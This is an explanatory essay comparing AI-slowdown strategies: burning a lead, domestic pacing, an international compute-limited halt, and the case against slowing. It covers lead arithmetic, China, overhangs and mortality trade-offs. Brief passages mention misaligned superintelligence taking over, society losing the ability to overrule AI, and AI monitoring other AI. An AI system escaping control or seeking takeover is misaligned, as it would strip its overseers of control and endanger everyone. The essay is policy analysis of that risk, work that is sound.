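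The lead is too short even for the year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slows down as well. If US companies work at half speed and Chinese developers at a fraction *f* of their own full speed, a lead of *L* months delays the US companies by 0.5 × *L*/(*f* − 0.5) months before China catches up. (The formula assumes that both countries have the same full speed.)

| US lead | China's slowdown for a one-year US delay | China's slowdown for a two-year US delay |
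|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 38% | 44% |
| 8 months | 17% | 33% |

Chinese developers might slow down that much without any agreement if they depended heavily on copying American models. If they didn't, US companies would have to speed up again or let China pass them. Amodei's proposal therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured well.

The two sides also aim for different levels of safety. In Gan's simulation, a year's delay cuts the risk from 75% to 47%, which is still far above what the AI Futures Project would accept. Someone who thinks no better policy is available could support pacing on those figures, while someone who thinks China might agree to a deal would see them as a reason to seek one.

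The project would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, and the government would try to slow China down. Like the pause in Irving's proposal, this one would end if others didn't respond, so it doesn't fit Alexander's description of SURA.

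Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. His dispute with the project is therefore partly about evidence, though he hasn't said what evidence would persuade him.

### Halting until superintelligence is safe

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from the premise that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and that licensing wouldn't fix this because regulators don't know how to align such a system either.

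Some advocates of a full stop argue that partial slowdowns don't gain enough time. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These advocates conclude that all countries have to stop until researchers have solved the critical problems, which could take decades.

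Their proposed agreement has four main parts:

- **Training.** Countries ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.
- **Chips.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep the chips in a monitored facility.
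- **Research.** Countries ban work that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- **Existing models.** People can keep using today's AI.

Better algorithms would make such limits harder to enforce over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. The limit on training would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations over the same four and a half years to keep capabilities where they were. The ban on research would slow algorithmic progress. If it halved the pace, the limit could be lowered over nine years instead.

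A country could also secretly break the ban on research. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years after signing a treaty against such weapons. Carlsmith thinks any monitoring strict enough to rule out secret research on algorithms would itself be frightening. He expects a large coalition could reliably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, but doubts it could do so for decades.

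If he is right, a halt would in practice be a long partial slowdown, and its value would depend on what researchers learned before it broke down. A very strict ban could leave them with little to study. Some supporters of a halt would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on human biology. He prefers alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work.

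Ending a halt safely is also difficult. A domestic regulator can examine a company's secrets and approve its next model, much as aviation authorities approve aircraft. An international body would include people from rival countries, so the United States would expect anything it disclosed to that body to reach Beijing. A halt avoids this problem while the body approves nothing, but someone eventually has to decide that development may resume.

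Scher and colleagues accept that under their proposal the United States would give up its technological lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and people would go without some of the benefits of better AI. They still consider racing worse. The proposal is meant to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, and they warn that further advances could make it less effective. A superhuman AI researcher could exist in 2027, so governments may have little time left to adopt the proposal.

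In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also argues against building superintelligence, because every other plan he knows of leads to people handing control to AI, or to something at least as bad. His argument applies even if developers solve alignment, because a society could come to depend on AI systems that work as designed and lose the ability to overrule them. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants to use AI to monitor other AI so that people stay in control. Mowshowitz says that even this would need a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

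### Not slowing down

The case against any slowdown usually rests on lost benefits, losing to China or the concentration of power.

wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. According to the post, short-term progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an AI winter (a long period of low funding and slow progress). Superintelligence might then never arrive.

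Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long because people won't forget about such a valuable technology. Grace compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. The argument about investors is also weaker against a partial slowdown, since companies could still sell their existing models and use the money to buy more chips.

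Even a short delay could mean that people die whom advanced AI would have saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out how long a delay is justified, counting only people who are alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, each year of delay has to lower the risk from superintelligence by more than people's ordinary risk of dying in that year. Carlsmith reports that the best delay in Bostrom's models is generally a few years at most.

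Carlsmith puts the ordinary risk of death at 0.75% a year, or about 60 million deaths. A three-month slowdown would therefore be worthwhile for people alive today if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year raises this to about 0.6 points. Even if only people alive today count, a short slowdown is a bad idea only if AI is already very safe, the extra time adds almost nothing to safety, or the slowdown does harm in some other way.

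The same arithmetic is much less favorable to a halt of several decades. If the risk were 10% and waiting removed all of it, people alive today would still lose by waiting more than about 13 years. The result changes if the aim is to protect future generations. Carlsmith puts the risk that something other than AI permanently ruins civilization at about 0.1% a year, so removing a 10% risk from AI would justify waiting up to a century. These figures assume superintelligence would remove the other dangers completely, an assumption that favors going faster.

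Some opponents of slowing deny that the danger is close. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Decker argues that if leading companies paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. But Decker also says that if a dangerous situation arises, companies can lower the risk by delaying, though only if they have a lead. That is close to Alexander's position. Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, sponsors Decker, who says the views are independent.

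In Mechanize's essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics who say the company's work will destroy the world offer no standard argument to answer. A commenter objected that the essay treats only empirical evidence as a real argument. The Hugging Face incident has since provided some empirical evidence, though it doesn't show that a much more capable system would have the goal of taking over the world.

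Carlsmith makes the strongest version of the argument about China, though he doesn't conclude that nobody should slow down. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian governments gain lasting power. Domestic rules could make democratic countries lose their lead, and an international agreement could give their rivals time and technical secrets. How much this matters depends on how likely anyone is to control superintelligence, because a misaligned system would be as dangerous for the winner of the race as for the loser.

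Racing also creates security risks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they believed AI could give the United States a decisive advantage, even if it couldn't. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries.

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. This worry applies most to plans that merge AI development into a single project or rely on one country to enforce the rules by military force. It applies much less to ordinary domestic regulation, because a regulator can block a model without owning one. A race can also concentrate power in whichever company or government wins. The worry is therefore a better argument against some ways of enforcing a slowdown than against slowing down at all.

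### The overhang objection

Another objection is that progress could jump after a pause. While companies hold back, they build up an "overhang" of unused compute and research ideas, which they can use all at once when they resume. Carlsmith mentions the danger that society won't have adapted to the sudden advance.

Suppose AI is at level 6, normally gains one level a month, and becomes dangerous between levels 10 and 14. Companies pause for six months, then use the chips they have stockpiled to advance twice as fast.

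| | Reaches level 10 | Reaches level 14 | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 4 | Month 8 | 4 months |
| Pause, then double speed | Month 8 | Month 10 | 2 months |
| Pause, then normal speed | Month 10 | Month 14 | 4 months |

Even with the overhang, the pause delays the danger by four months, but researchers then have only half as long to work with models in the dangerous range. The delay is worthwhile if they can solve the problem using level 6 models, but not if they need stronger models to find out what goes wrong. Doubling the speed is also a severe assumption. If compute doubled during the pause, research would restart about 1.4 times as fast, by Parrack's estimate of how much extra compute helps.

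felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, concludes that a slowdown should take AI slowly through the range of capabilities in which safety work helps most. In the example, companies would keep a speed limit after the pause, or skip the pause and slow down at level 10. Carlsmith's proposal for standards that apply again at each level would have a similar effect. Governments could also limit the number of new chips during a pause, so that less compute built up.

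Worry about overhangs can also lead people to support faster progress now, to keep unused capability from building up. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this argument dangerous. It argues that if progress is exponential, a small early gain can bring dangerous AI much closer, and that if every safety researcher reasoned this way, their small contributions would soon add up.

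Partial slowdowns create overhangs too. Under a cap on research compute, companies keep buying chips to serve customers and could switch them to research when the cap ends. When a waiting period ends, researchers suddenly gain access to a better model. A government can limit the jump by relaxing either rule gradually.

The overhang objection also conflicts with the fear of an AI winter. Progress jumps after a pause if companies keep buying chips, but stalls if investors leave. Either outcome is possible, but a critic can't treat both as likely results of the same pause.

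### The beliefs that separate the camps

| | Burn the lead late | Pace at home | Halt | Do not slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much extra time does alignment need? | A lead's worth may be enough | A year or two would help greatly | Possibly decades | Little or none |
| Can developers recognise the danger in time? | Yes, if they take it seriously | Yes, with outside evaluators | Not reliably | The danger is distant or small |
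| Will China slow down too? | Probably not | Perhaps later | Yes, once its leaders see the risk | No |

The table simplifies each camp, and some people combine answers from different columns. The AI Futures Project agrees with supporters of a halt that alignment may need many years, but would resume development if negotiations with China failed. Alexander wants a global pause and disagrees with Vitalik mainly about what to do if there isn't one. Mowshowitz says the practical differences between Alexander and the supporters of SURA are smaller than they appear, because preparing for a pause can also help prepare for a race, and vice versa.

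The choice depends most on how long one thinks alignment will take. If a few weeks with very capable AI were enough, a company could reasonably stay ahead and wait. If it takes ten years, even the entire US lead would cover only a small part of that time, and the remaining options are a durable agreement or not building superintelligence.

Better evidence wouldn't settle every disagreement. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations than Bostrom does, which is partly why he favors longer delays. Some supporters of SURA believe it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, even if a less careful company would build it otherwise. Someone with that view would leave a frontier company even if Alexander were right about the odds.
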